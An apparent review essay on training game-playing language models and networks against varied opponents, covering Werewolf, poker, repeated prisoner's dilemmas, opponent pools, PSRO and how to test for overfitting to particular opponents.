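Fixed opponents did better in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, a November study by He, Li and colleagues (2026). In its games, a majority tries to identify hidden players through conversation and votes. In Werewolves, for example, villagers vote out suspects while the werewolves pretend to be villagers. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on three such games and kept three others for testing.

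The model first imitated turns from games that stronger models had won. It then trained with GRPO for about 52,000 games, with a reward for winning. It held one seat, frozen copies of the imitation-trained model played its teammates, and Gemma-3-27B, a larger Google model, played the other team. In the tests it controlled a whole team:

| Wins against Gemma-3-27B | Untrained | After imitation | After GRPO |
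|---|---|---|---|
| Three training games | 33% | 57% | 81% |
| Three new games | 39% | 40% | 54% |

The second row tests new rules against the same opponent. To test a new opponent, He and colleagues used Qwen3.8-27B, which never appeared in training. GRPO raised the win rate against it from 46% to 57% on the training games and from 32% to 38% on the new ones, about half the gains against Gemma or less. Splitting the results by side shows where the difference arose:

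| Side and opponent, all six games | Untrained | After imitation | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority against Gemma | 26% | 44% | 61% |
| Majority against Qwen3.8 | 31% | 41% | 57% |
| Hidden side against Gemma | 46% | 52% | 74% |
| Hidden side against Qwen3.8 | 27% | 38% | 38% |

The majority learned to share information and coordinate its votes, and this worked equally well against the new opponent. The hidden side gained 22 points against Gemma but nothing against Qwen3.8. He and colleagues conclude that the hidden side had adapted its deception to Gemma. Imitation had helped the hidden side against both models, perhaps because the imitated games came from matches against nine different models.

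*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) is consistent with the result for the majority. A model trained by reinforcement learning won 72% to 96% of its games against a range of other models. The main measure was the good side's win rate.

Some of the teamwork was crude. In one game of Werewolves, a villager who had learned another player's role spoke against two players for accusing Shirley. The other villagers, including Shirley, repeated the speech almost word for word, with Shirley referring to herself in the third person. They voted out a werewolf and won.

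Longer training made the overfitting clear. Between updates 180 and 240, the win rate rose from 81% to 86% on the training games but fell from 54% to 45% on the new games. The 54% is favourable because the researchers chose that checkpoint by its results on the new games. A second run had fallen to 38% by the same point. Ten shorter runs, which the researchers evaluated at a fixed point, averaged 46%, above the 40% after imitation.

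Self-play initially did as well as the main method. After 40 updates, the self-play model won 69% of the training games against Gemma, which it had never played before, compared with 68% for the main method. Near update 90, it began writing until it hit the length limit, and training collapsed even after a restart. The collapse shows that this training run was unstable, but it is little evidence about whether a model's current self makes a good opponent.

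### Budget, test opponents and type of game

The results for fixed opponents conflict less than they seem to, because the training setups differed. Patwa's learner trained against only one predictable bot. A-plus trained against 30 fixed opponents and still played about 42% of its last games against past versions of itself. Training against a single bot can give worse results even if adding a varied set of fixed opponents to self-play gives better ones.

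The results for past selves depend more on the training budget and on what the tests measure. Vinyals and colleagues compared four ways of choosing opponents in a simplified version of StarCraft, with a limited budget and no exploiters:

| Training opponents | Rating against test players | Lowest win rate against any past version |
|---|---|---|
| Current self | 1519 | 46% |
| Past versions, equally often | 1143 | 69% |
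| Past versions, hard ones more often | 1273 | 70% |
| Half current self, half hard past versions | 1540 | 71% |

The 376-point rating gap between the first two rows means that the higher-rated player wins about 90% of games. Current self-play produced much faster learning than training on past versions alone, in line with Patwa's result, but it also caused more forgetting, which tests against Patwa's three bots would not have revealed. The half-and-half mixture kept the speed and avoided most of the forgetting. Adding exploiters raised the rating further, to 1824.

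With a fixed opponent, by contrast, the problems appear later in training. The model that He and colleagues trained against Gemma gained useful skills early, then lost some of them as training continued. A short run can therefore make training against past selves look wasteful and hide the harm of training against a fixed opponent.

The type of game also matters. The guarantee for fictitious play holds for two-player zero-sum games, so it doesn't cover Big 2, which has four players. In the hidden-role games, even two sides of the same game differed. Villagers win by agreeing on public evidence, which is useful against most opponents. A werewolf has to mislead particular players, so its success depends more on who they are, and training against a single model prepares it less well for others.

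## Training players to adapt to unfamiliar opponents

In the game Werewolf, a werewolf player that has learned to deceive one model may fail against another. It could play as safely as possible against everyone, but it would then gain little from an opponent's mistakes. Alternatively, it can be trained to identify what kind of opponent it faces during play and respond accordingly. Its weights are fixed by then, so its only information about a new opponent comes from the moves it has seen.

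### How sure a player needs to be

Suppose a player thinks it has spotted a weakness. Compared with playing safe, exploiting the weakness gains g points if the player is right and loses L points if it is wrong. If w is the chance that it is right, exploiting pays when

w · g > (1 − w) · L, which means w > L / (g + L)

Some of the flawed poker players in Li and Huang's experiments made such small errors that even a perfect response gained only about 0.2 chips a hand. A full best response to such a player could lose about 3 chips a hand to an opponent who countered it, so a player should be about 94% sure that its opponent won't do so before it commits fully. The probing policy that failed against grim trigger was certain after a single round.

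An opponent may also fake a weakness. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) describes an opponent that plays badly at first and then punishes the response. When Li and Huang simulated this, a player with no limit on its risk lost 1.25 chips a hand. Even without deception, adapting to one opponent can make a player easier for a second opponent to exploit. *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition* (2022) reports this effect in experiments with small networks.

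Li and Huang address this by capping the possible loss. Their program counts how often the opponent takes each action in each kind of situation. It tries to exploit the opponent only when those frequencies differ from unexploitable play by more than chance would explain, and it assumes the smallest weakness that fits the data. It then computes a restricted response and how much that response could lose to a perfect opponent. If the possible loss is more than 0.15 chips a hand, the program tries a more cautious response. Against the bait, the program lost only 0.009 chips a hand.

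Against 24 flawed opponents, however, the capped player was gaining only 0.21 chips a hand by the end of 800 hands, about 18% of what a player that knew every opponent's strategy would gain. Much of the difficulty was in confirming small weaknesses. Detecting that an opponent takes some action 28% of the time instead of 10% needs around 1,000 observations, and 800 hands provided only tens for each kind of situation. Dropping the cap would not have helped much, since a player that used the full best response half the time gained 0.23 chips a hand and could have lost 2.04.

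*Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes another rule, from Ganzfried and Sandholm, which is to risk no more than the player has already won through the opponent's mistakes. A poker player can build up these winnings while playing safely, because safe play profits from some blunders. In rock-paper-scissors, safe play means choosing each move with equal probability, which averages 0 against every opponent, so the rule never permits exploitation.

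These guarantees depend on exact calculations that are practical only in small games, so a language model has to learn from experience how much to rely on its inferences.

### Notes carried from one game to the next

In *From Player to Master*, Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write notes about an opponent for a second one to use. Both were copies of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and training changed only the note-writer's weights. The games were six-round rock-paper-scissors and two-player limit Texas hold'em. Each poker game consisted of two hands with the same cards and the seats swapped, which removes much of the luck.

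After each game, the note-writer reads the record of play and its own previous notes. It writes a new version of up to 512 tokens (word fragments) in three parts:

- an analysis of what the opponent did and whether the last advice worked
- a list of hypotheses about the opponent, with the evidence for each and whether later games have confirmed it
- short instructions for the next game.

The player receives only the instructions. The note-writer gets all three parts back after the next game, so it can drop a failed hypothesis.

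Cai and colleagues trained the player with GRPO on series of three games, with 16 attempts at each series. They rewarded each set of notes with the player's score in the next game. In poker, all 16 attempts used the same cards. When they tried rewarding notes for all the later games in the series, the poker result fell from 2.03 chips a game to 0.61, which they attribute to the extra luck in later games. But rewarding only the next game gives no credit for a test that lowers the score at first and raises it two games later.

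The opponents were also copies of the same 14-billion-parameter model, each given written instructions. In poker, the instructions varied how often the opponent folded, called or raised, at which stage it became aggressive, and whether it set traps. One opponent only checked and called until the fourth shared card, then raised as much as possible with any pair or a promising hand. In rock-paper-scissors, some opponents followed fixed sequences, some reacted to the last round, and others used rules with several steps. Experienced players wrote the first strategies, a language model produced variations, and people checked that the opponents played as instructed.

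Training used 32 opponents in rock-paper-scissors and 45 in poker. Another 32 and 9 were held out. The held-out opponents had similar aims to the training ones but different triggers, or showed their habits at a different stage of the game. These are the average scores over five games:

| What the player received | Rock-paper-scissors | Poker (chips) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 | −1.36 |
| Full record of earlier games | 0.02 | −1.22 |
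| Notes from the untrained model | 0.21 | −0.23 |
| Notes from DeepSeek-V3.2, a larger model | 1.64 | −0.78 |
| The opponent's own instructions | 0.75 | −0.48 |
| A counter-strategy written by a human expert | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Notes from the trained model | 3.28 | 2.03 |

The rock-paper-scissors score is rounds won minus rounds lost, with a maximum of 6. Cai and colleagues do not report separate scores against the training opponents, so the results don't show how much the player's score dropped against new ones.

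The trained notes also helped a much larger player, Qwen3-235B-A22B, which scored 3.27 and 1.31 with them. Knowing exactly how the opponent would play helped the smaller player surprisingly little, because it still had to turn that knowledge into moves. Training therefore partly taught the note-writer to give instructions the player could follow.

### Advice for one opponent or for all of them

Cai and colleagues also had players face one opponent for five games and then either continue against it or switch to another, keeping their notes. Comparing the next five games with a fresh start shows how much the notes depended on the opponent:

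| Earlier games | Rock-paper-scissors | Poker (chips) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.28 | 2.03 |
| Five against a different opponent | 2.56 | 3.26 |
| Five against the same opponent | 5.22 | 3.58 |

Notes about the wrong opponent were worse than no notes in rock-paper-scissors, as one would expect if they described an individual, but in poker they helped almost as much as notes about the right opponent. This is partly because a fresh start includes one game without notes. If the score in that game was the usual −1.36, the other four averaged about 2.9, still below 3.26.

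So the poker notes probably contained much advice that worked against most of these opponents. In one recorded series, the instructions were essentially to raise more often and not fold to raises. Every opponent was the same model underneath, so such advice might exploit habits they all shared. Cai and colleagues instead take the result as a sign that the note-writer can revise its beliefs. That may also be true, because it kept updating the notes after the switch. Freezing the notes at the switch would help separate the two explanations.

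The notes can also go out of date. When the poker opponent changed every two games, the score fell from 2.03 to 1.21. It fell to 1.25 against an opponent that kept its own notes, written by DeepSeek-V3.2. Both are still far above the −1.36 scored without notes.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, trained the player itself, a Qwen3-4B model that wrote a reflection after each game of a three-game series. They rewarded the improvement from each game to the next. If the scores are R₁, R₂ and R₃, the rewards add up to

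R₁ + (R₂ − R₁) + (R₃ − R₂) = R₃

Before discounting, only the last game counts, so the player can give up early points to learn about its opponent. In tic-tac-toe, the player had a 67% success rate against a search program, compared with 41% after ordinary training on single games.

The evidence that it adapted to new opponents is weaker. Its draw rate against a much stronger search program rose from 81% to 100% over the series, but the study's main measure counts a series as successful once any game so far has succeeded. If draws were counted this way, a player that drew 81% of its games and never adapted would reach 99% after three games. In a tiny form of poker, ordinary training did just as well, and the untrained model was less than one percentage point behind.

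### A poker player that remembers earlier hands

*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) gave a small neural network, not a language model, a record of every earlier hand against the same opponent. One part of the network summarises each past hand, and another combines the summaries. Separate parts handle the current hand, so the researchers could hide the record and see how much it mattered.

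The network trained against three groups of opponents at once:

- A league of its strongest past versions was there to teach sound play. A new version entered only if it was rated above the weakest member.
- Seven or eight deliberately flawed players, depending on the game, supplied obvious weaknesses. One raised 95% of the time, one almost always folded and one always called.
- A buffer of past versions, chosen regardless of strength, supplied less obvious flaws. These versions could also use their own record of earlier hands, so they adapted during a session.

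Those are the groups' intended roles, but Murgoci and colleagues did not remove the groups one at a time, so the separate contribution of each is unknown. They also trained a network against all three groups without giving it the record of its opponents' past actions, and it did worse against the flawed players. Varied opponents therefore helped less without that record.

The tests used Kuhn poker, which has three cards, and Leduc hold'em, which has six. These are average winnings per hand against flawed players, in big blinds (the standard unit of betting):

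| | Leduc, familiar | Leduc, new | Kuhn, familiar | Kuhn, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the record | 1.10 | 1.16 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Record hidden | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Unexploitable strategy | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Best possible | 1.53 | 1.92 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

The last row shows the most that a perfect response could win from each opponent, averaged across opponents. In Leduc, hiding the record cut the network's winnings by about half, so the network clearly used it.

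Murgoci and colleagues' network can exploit players it has never met, but noticeably less well than the ones it trained on. As a share of the best possible result, its winnings fell from 72% against familiar opponents to 60% against new ones in Leduc, and from about 94% to 49% in Kuhn. Murgoci and colleagues conclude that the network exploits both groups equally well. This is true of raw winnings in Leduc, but the new opponents there also had larger weaknesses.

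Learning to exploit weak players does not seem to have made the network worse against a strong one. In Leduc, both it and a version trained only in the league nearly broke even with an unexploitable player. But this doesn't show that the network is hard to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that always chooses paper also breaks even with the even mix, because the even mix doesn't exploit predictable play. Murgoci and colleagues did not freeze the network and train a new opponent to beat it. They also did not test it against an opponent that feigns a weakness, which is the obvious way to attack a player that relies on past hands.

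### Winning without understanding the opponent

The score alone does not show how a player adapted. *Beyond Successful Play* examined this in its two-move game, in which the seeker gains a point for matching the hider's move and loses one otherwise. One version of Qwen2.5-7B, trained with GRPO on games against a frozen copy of itself, had these average scores over 50 rounds:

| Opponent | As seeker | As hider |
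|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +26.9 | +27.2 |
| Second-order reasoner | −1.5 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | −11.9 | −10.4 |

Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if it won and switches if it lost. The second-order reasoner is a program that models how the other player learns about it.

A player can beat a win-stay, lose-shift opponent without understanding its strategy or even watching its moves. Alternating between the two moves wins every round after the first. Suppose the hider plays win-stay, lose-shift. If the seeker has just matched the hider, the hider will switch, so the seeker should switch too. If the seeker failed to match, the hider will repeat its move, which is the one the seeker didn't choose, so the seeker should again switch. The same holds with the roles reversed. The larger Qwen2.5-72B, with no training on the game, scored 48 in each of 20 matches, exactly what alternating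 earns after a lost first round. An opponent that looks for patterns could exploit a player that always alternates.

The paper therefore tests models in three separate ways. It measures their scores in live games, shows them recorded games and asks how likely the opponent is to make each move next, and gives them information they would normally have to infer, such as the opponent's type or what the opponent currently expects. Because most of the opponents are programs with known rules, the researchers can compare the models' forecasts with the true probabilities.

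A player can score well with inaccurate forecasts because the best move depends only on which of the opponent's moves is more likely. A forecast of 55% leads to the same choice as one of 95%. One version of Qwen2.5-7B, trained on examples of good moves, played much better against the second-order reasoner. But its forecasts on six recorded games were less accurate than always answering 50%, with an average squared error of 0.131 compared with 0.052.

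Training on the probabilities themselves worked better, but mainly when the model was also given the opponent's type and settings. Its error was 0.012 with that information and 0.052 without it. Omitting the information from half the training examples reduced the error when the model was given only the record of play, though not for every type of opponent.

GPT-5.4 had a similar difficulty. It chose the best move in 36 of 54 decisions when it had to estimate what the opponent expected, and in 52 when it was given the correct value. The paper concludes that using correct information about an opponent is easier than inferring it, and that better play is evidence of adaptation but not of understanding.

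This fits the 27-point model, but the paper does not report that model's forecasts, so the only evidence is its scores. The GPT-5.4 comparison also covers only six games. Information is easy to use only when it is close to a decision. In this game, the opponent's expectation points almost directly to the right move, whereas the player in Cai and colleagues' experiments gained little from a full description of its opponent's strategy.

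### Trying more than one response

In games that allow cooperation, adapting also means recognising a partner worth cooperating with. In *REGAETuning out of Rabbit Holes in Mixed-Motive, Contextual Bandit Problems*, Pedersen and Crandall (2026) trained small networks to choose between ready-made strategies in each round. In their prisoner's dilemma, these were always-defect, always-cooperate and a strategy similar to tit-for-tat.

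They scored each network separately with uncooperative and cooperative partners, and took the lower score as its adaptability. A score near 1 is about as good as possible. Using the lower score prevents a network from making up for failure with one kind of partner by doing well with the other.

All the networks trained with the same partners but explored in one of two ways. With the usual method, a network mostly chose the strategy that already seemed best and tried a random one at most 10% of the time. With the alternative, it first chose entirely at random and learned from the results, then played what seemed best and learned again. Mean adaptability over three games was 0.19 with the usual method and 0.42 with the alternative.

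The usual method produced players that hardly adapted. In a version of the stag hunt, 41 of 90 networks trained this way always pursued the hare and the other 49 always pursued the stag, whoever their partners were. In the prisoner's dilemma, one group of these networks scored 0.97 against defectors but only 0.06 with cooperative partners.

A varied pool may not teach adaptation if the learner settles on one response before trying others. GRPO has the same weakness because it can only compare moves that the model makes. If a model defects in every attempt, it will not learn what cooperation earns, however many reciprocal partners it meets.

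Even the better networks scored at most 0.52 for adaptability in the prisoner's dilemma. Simply playing tit-for-tat in every round would have scored about 0.97, because it cooperates fully with the cooperative partners and loses only the first round to a defector. Pedersen and Crandall warn that random exploration may have worked well because the networks chose between a few complete strategies. A language model that chooses individual moves would be much less likely to find sustained reciprocity by chance.

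## What a varied pool must contain and how to test it

Trying many responses helps a learner only if some opponent in the pool rewards the right response. Including every possible opponent would guarantee that, but there are far too many to include.

A deterministic memory-one strategy consists of a first move and a response to each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. With two moves to choose from each time, there are 2⁵ = 32 such strategies. Only 26 of them play differently when nobody makes errors, because some differ only in situations they never reach. A player could easily train against all 32.

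Two rounds of memory give 16 possible histories, and so 2¹⁶ = 65,536 tables of responses. Including the openings multiplies this by 32, to about 2.1 million. Three rounds of memory give 2⁶⁴ tables, or about 18 billion billion, before counting openings. None of these strategies moves at random, counts defections over a whole match or sends messages.

### Seven ways in which opponents differ

A pool therefore has to be a sample, and whoever builds it has to decide which differences matter. In repeated games at least seven do. For each one, the table gives an example of a weakness that a pool without that kind of variation could miss, with scores for ten-round matches at the usual payoffs:

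| What varies | A failure it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Reaction to defection | A player trained on bots that ignore its moves always defects, and scores 14 against tit-for-tat instead of 30. |
| Forgiveness | A player that opens with a test defection scores 29 against tit-for-tat but 5 against grim trigger. |
| Memory | A player defects every other round because its opponent retaliates only after two defections in a row. It scores 40 there, but 23 against an opponent that stops cooperating for good after a third defection. |
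| Noise | After one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. |
| Learning | A player that adapts well to fixed strategies gives in to a learner that extorts it. |
| Game length | A player trained on one-round games defects from the start of a long match. |
| Messages | A player used to honest partners believes that scissors beat rock. |

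Three settings for each of the seven would already give 2,187 kinds of opponent. Training can draw combinations at random, but a test should also change one setting at a time, so that a drop in score can be traced to that setting.

Random draws need some care because sampling settings evenly may not produce an even spread of behaviour. Weis and colleagues' uniform draws, for example, rarely produced anything close to tit-for-tat. The pool also needs more than an occasional grim trigger to make test defections unprofitable.

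### Adding best responses one at a time

Instead of designing opponents by hand, researchers can let the training process produce them. Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, is a method that Lanctot and colleagues introduced in the 2017 paper on overfitting. It repeats four steps:

1. Play every policy in the pool against every other and record the average scores.
2. Find an equilibrium mixture of these policies, in which no policy from the pool would gain by replacing the mixture.
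3. Train a new policy to score as well as possible against that mixture.
4. Add the new policy to the pool.

Suppose a pool for rock-paper-scissors contains always-rock and always-paper. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium gives paper all the weight. The best response is scissors, which joins the pool. In the next round, the equilibrium gives each move a third of the weight. No policy can score above 0 against that mix, so the process stops. Fictitious play would have added another paper player instead of scissors. League training, with its exploiters, applies the same idea more loosely.

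PSRO can stop much too early in a social dilemma. If the pool starts with always-cooperate, the best response is always-defect. Defecting scores higher than cooperating against both policies (50 rather than 30 against always-cooperate, and 10 rather than 0 against always-defect), so PSRO gives always-defect all the weight, and the best response to it is to defect again. Tit-for-tat never enters the pool, because nothing in the current mixture rewards reciprocity. A designer of pools for such games has to include reciprocal opponents from the start or change what the learners are rewarded for.

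The results also depend on how good the best responses are. Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, had the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro write each best response as a Python program. They compared this with ordinary PSRO, which trains a neural network at each step. After 20 rounds of either method, the final mixture played matches of 1,000 throws of rock-paper-scissors against 43 hand-written bots from past competitions. The averages over five seeds, in points per match, were:

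| How the method produced best responses | Average score | Loss to the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Program, improved by evolutionary search | 50.5 | 25.2 |
| Program, revised if losing, with opponents' code in the prompt | 159.8 | 37.7 |
| Program, revised if losing, with descriptions of opponents | 99.3 | 31.6 |
| Program, first draft only, with descriptions | 130.2 | 66.7 |
| Neural network | −108.9 | 423.2 |

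Random throws would average about 0 against every bot, so the neural version did worse than chance. Among the programs, evolutionary search had the smallest worst loss but also the lowest average. Hennes and colleagues explain that weak opponents lose their weight in the equilibrium, so the search isn't rewarded for learning to exploit them. The worst losses varied a lot between seeds (25.2 ± 20.3 for evolutionary search), so the order of the programs in the last column is uncertain.

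Programs written from the opponents' code scored higher on average than those written from descriptions, which suggests that summarising a pool can lose useful details. *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (2026) describes a method in which a language model is prompted to merge several past opponents into one written policy, keeping what they have in common. The next player then learns to beat that policy. But always-cooperate and grim trigger behave alike only until the other player defects, so a summary of what they share would leave out how each responds to defection, which a player needs to know before it tries defecting.

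### Keeping the best opponent of each type

Quality-diversity search looks for a collection of good players that differ from one another, instead of a single best one. Its best-known algorithm, MAP-Elites, sorts players into cells by behaviour and keeps the highest-scoring player found so far in each. It makes new candidates by slightly changing players it has kept.

The method needs a definition of "different". *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (Anne, Turati and colleagues, 2026) compared several definitions using very small neural networks in three games: Pong, a chase between a cat and a mouse, and a chase with two players on each side. Its algorithm improves one side against 50 fixed opponents, selects 50 of the resulting players, and then improves the other side against those. This continues for ten generations.

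The original version of the algorithm selected players whose matches looked different in a picture of everyone's movements. The new version has each candidate play the current 50 opponents and ranks those opponents by how well they did against it. It then groups candidates that produce similar rankings and keeps the strongest from each group.

Scores from the iterated prisoner's dilemma show why this is a useful definition. Always-defect, tit-for-tat and the probing policy finish in these orders against five opponents:

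| Opponent | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | Always-defect (50) | Probing (48) | Tit-for-tat (30) |
| Tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat (30) | Probing (29) | Always-defect (14) |
| Grim trigger | Tit-for-tat (30) | Always-defect (14) | Probing (5) |
| Always-defect | Always-defect (10) | Tit-for-tat (9) | Probing (1) |
| Alternates, starting with cooperation | Always-defect (30) | Tit-for-tat (23) | Probing (17) |

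The three players rank in the same order against the alternating bot as against always-defect, so the alternating bot adds little to the pool even though it plays very differently. Grim trigger and always-cooperate often play alike, but the players rank in a completely different order against each.

Anne and colleagues ran each version 20 times with the same total number of matches, then had the final players from all versions meet. For the cats, the median results were:

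| How the algorithm selected opponents | Wins by the best cat | Best cat's result against the hardest mouse for the group |
|---|---|---|
| By the rankings they produce | 56.7% | 0.81 |
| By how their matches look | 42.0% | 0.47 |
| At random | 39.5% | 0.48 |

A result above 0.5 means the cat caught the mouse. In a typical run, the group selected by rankings therefore had at least one cat that could catch each mouse, while every other group failed to catch at least one mouse with any of its cats. No single cat caught all the mice, so the group would be a better test than its best member. For mice, the differences were much smaller, 87.4% against about 85%.

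Choosing by appearance was no better than choosing at random. This agrees with TextCraft, where the most useful training bot played quite unlike the language models that Luna met later. But the extra matches needed to rank candidates used a third of the total budget, which would be a heavy burden if every player were a language model.

### Copies of one language model

The easiest way to fill a pool of opponents for a language model is to run another model many times, perhaps with more randomness in its answers. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026) measured how varied Qwen3-8B's play is in ordinary tic-tac-toe and three variants, before and after training it to imitate good moves. They asked the model for eight moves in each of several hundred positions and calculated how widely the answers were spread.

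Letting the model reason before it moved reduced the variety of its moves in 21 of 24 comparisons. In the other three, the model already chose the same move almost every time. Reasoning clearly improved accuracy only in ordinary tic-tac-toe. Sha and colleagues suggest that the model starts with a slight preference for one move and then uses its reasoning to justify that move.

Optimising the prompt narrowed play even further. In 200 games against a simple rule-based bot, the model produced 96 different sequences of moves with the original prompt and 6 with the optimised one. Against a perfect player it produced only 2. Running 200 games against such an opponent therefore gives a designer far fewer than 200 different games to learn from.

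Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, increased variety before the imitation training but hardly did so afterwards. Going from 0.3 to 0.8 raised the measure of variety by 0.73 in the original model and by 0.09 in the trained one. Even where a higher temperature works, it mostly adds noise, which is one of the seven differences in the list. Occasionally picking an unusual word does not turn a model that forgives every defection into one that plays grim trigger.

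Training on every optimal move in a position, instead of a single example, preserved more of the variety. Giving opponents different instructions can also help, as in the poker experiments of Cai and colleagues, though opponents built on the same model may still share habits.

Mixing models from different companies should widen the pool more. The Decoder describes a tournament in which OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when punished, Google's Gemini took advantage of opportunities, and Anthropic's Claude was cooperative but flexible. When only language models played, all of them cooperated much more. A pool of only language models may therefore contain few determined defectors, so it still needs some scripted ones.

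### Variety that taught the wrong lesson

More variety can also make a player worse. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four language models play a sequence of games meant to teach cooperation. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote lessons from the record of play, and these went into the prompts for the next game. The models' weights did not change.

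The last game was a ten-round public goods game. Players contribute tokens to a pot, which grows by 60% before they share it, so the group gains from each contribution but the contributor loses. They can also pay to punish each other. The full sequence began with a two-player and a four-player prisoner's dilemma of three rounds each, followed by a three-round public goods game without punishment. The average payoffs in the last game were:

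| Preparation for the last game | Average payoff | Change from no preparation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 211.7 | – |
| Short public goods game only | 199.0 | −6.0% |
| All the games, in random order | 182.0 | −14.0% |
| All the games, in the planned order | 153.6 | −27.4% |
| Planned order, with neutral lessons | 251.1 | +18.6% |

The last row is the most informative because its players went through the same games but with generic lessons, such as advice to consider their options carefully. They did better than players with no preparation, so the games themselves were not the problem. Players with strategic lessons had turned a correct observation about three-round games into a general expectation of betrayal. One model cited the earlier dilemmas as its reason for defecting in the first of ten rounds. Such pessimism appeared in 62% of the reasoning examined from the full sequence, and in less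 than 5% with neutral lessons.

The size of the effect is less certain. Another experiment in the paper appears to use the same game without lessons, and the average there was 184.4. A fall from 184.4 to 153.6 is 17%. The paper also reports 0% cooperation with both the strategic and the neutral lessons, so more cooperation, as measured there, can't explain the higher payoffs. Players with neutral lessons may have spent less on punishment.

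Reinforcement learning could produce the same mistake without any written lessons. If a player trains on short matches first and long ones later, it may already be defecting in every attempt when the long ones start. Mixing the lengths from the beginning and telling the player which kind of match it is in would make that less likely.

Letting players send messages also had mixed effects. In the same public goods game, a one-word message raised contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered the average payoff from 184.4 to 127.5. According to Madmoun and Lahlou, players who announced that they would cooperate became targets for exploitation and punishment. When the pot quadrupled instead of growing by 60%, everyone contributed and payoffs rose slightly. Judged only by the number of cooperative moves, both results would have looked like successes.

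### Meeting strangers' agents

In most experiments so far, the same researchers chose both the training and the test opponents. The MindGames competition at the 2025 NeurIPS conference came closer to testing play against strangers, with 944 agents from 76 teams. One track combined Colonel Blotto (a contest over battlefields), the word game Codenames and a three-player prisoner's dilemma.

The three-player prisoner's dilemma lasts five rounds. In each round the players talk, then decide separately for each of the other two whether to cooperate. Each round uses the standard payoffs, but at the end the player with the highest total gets +1 and the others get −1. Players who tie for first all get +1. Five rounds is just long enough for two tit-for-tat players to beat a constant defector.

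A team called In2AI won the track, both among small models and in the open division. It had trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning against a schedule of other companies' models, without self-play. *MINDGAMES* describes two phases:

- At first the only opponent was gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model. Different instructions made it aggressive, cooperative, unpredictable or analytical, so the learner could pick up the rules and basic strategy from opponents that were not too strong.
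- Then GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Qwen3-235B joined the pool. The learner met the expensive models less often, and the opponents from the first phase stayed in the pool to the end.

The program also rotated the games, the roles and the order of play. In the open division the 8-billion-parameter model finished with a rating of 38.0, just ahead of another team's prompted GPT-5 at 37.1, but the runner-up's best entry was rated higher in Colonel Blotto.

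It is unclear how much of this success came from the choice of opponents, because In2AI also changed how it assigned credit to individual moves, penalised replies that broke the rules and tuned the settings for each game. Nobody tested the training without the opponent schedule. The runner-up was also only partly unfamiliar, since In2AI had trained against GPT-5.

Another team, RLGaming, trained a small model to imitate games played by other models and by rule-based bots, including bots that defected in the dilemma. It reported that its agents drifted towards always defecting, and its small model won 1.9% of its dilemma games, compared with 97.9% for In2AI's. The Odyssean team trained against models from different stages of training and found that training against one opponent led to overfitting, while training against several was unstable. Its small model lost nearly all its Colonel Blotto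 games through invalid moves, so its ranking in that game is weak evidence about its training pool.

The paper does not report how often anyone cooperated, but the published win rates give a partial answer. Calculated from their win rates and game counts, the five small models with results for the dilemma won 302 times in 906 appearances, which is 302 games at three players each. If they played only each other, every game had exactly one winner, so three players never all cooperated to the end, because they would have tied. In2AI's model must have finished ahead of both opponents in almost every game, but it is still unknown whether it mostly cooperated and betrayed them late or defected more throughout. The organisers released the moves from all 7,556 dilemma games, so anyone could check.

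The competition also shows why the wording of replies is a poor measure of variety. In the dilemma, the small models' replies all scored above 0.8 out of 1 on a standard measure of text similarity, yet one model won nearly all its games and another almost none.

### A frozen reference set

The organisers froze a few of the best small agents as standard opponents so that new agents can be tested now that the competition is over. Three cover the dilemma, Colonel Blotto and Codenames, and four cover Secret Mafia, a hidden-role game. Each new agent plays a fixed schedule of 198 games, which makes results from different laboratories comparable. The reference agents' ratings never change, partly because agents in the competition's first stage had inflated their ratings by repeatedly beating weak house opponents.

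With 36 games in the dilemma, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way, too wide to distinguish an agent that wins 50% of its games from one that wins 60%.

Tuning to the reference agents is a bigger risk. They are public, so a team can train against them directly. A team can also overfit without training on them, by testing 50 versions of its own agent and publishing the one that does best against these three. Either way, the score would measure success against opponents that had effectively joined the training pool. The organisers also note that the set will become less representative of future competitors as new agents appear. Regularly replacing some of the agents and keeping a few private until the final test would reduce both problems.

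### A test protocol

A better test is to choose, before training, a type of opponent to hold out entirely. If a pool contains twenty slightly different versions of tit-for-tat, holding out five of them tests almost nothing. Holding out every opponent that never forgives shows whether the player can cope with a kind of punishment it has not seen. When the opponents are language models, this means holding out a whole model family rather than one version or prompt. Repeating the training with a different type held out each time shows which missing types matter most.

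Researchers can check the split between training and held-out opponents with the ranking method of Anne and colleagues, by running a few simple players against every opponent. If the players finish in the same order against a held-out opponent as against a training opponent, the held-out opponent may be less new than it looks. In TextCraft, this check might have shown that Sonnet resembled the Defensive bot. Opponents used to choose between versions of a player also count as training opponents.

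The report should give the score against each opponent separately. Suppose the probing policy scores 29 points against tit-for-tat and 5 against grim trigger. If it plays nine copies of tit-for-tat and one grim trigger, it averages 26.6, not far below the 30 that tit-for-tat would earn. Averaged by type, it scores 17. The separate scores show that it does badly against grim trigger, and they don't depend on how many copies of each opponent the tester included. Simple reference players, such as always-defect and tit-for-tat, should play the same opponents to show what a good score is.

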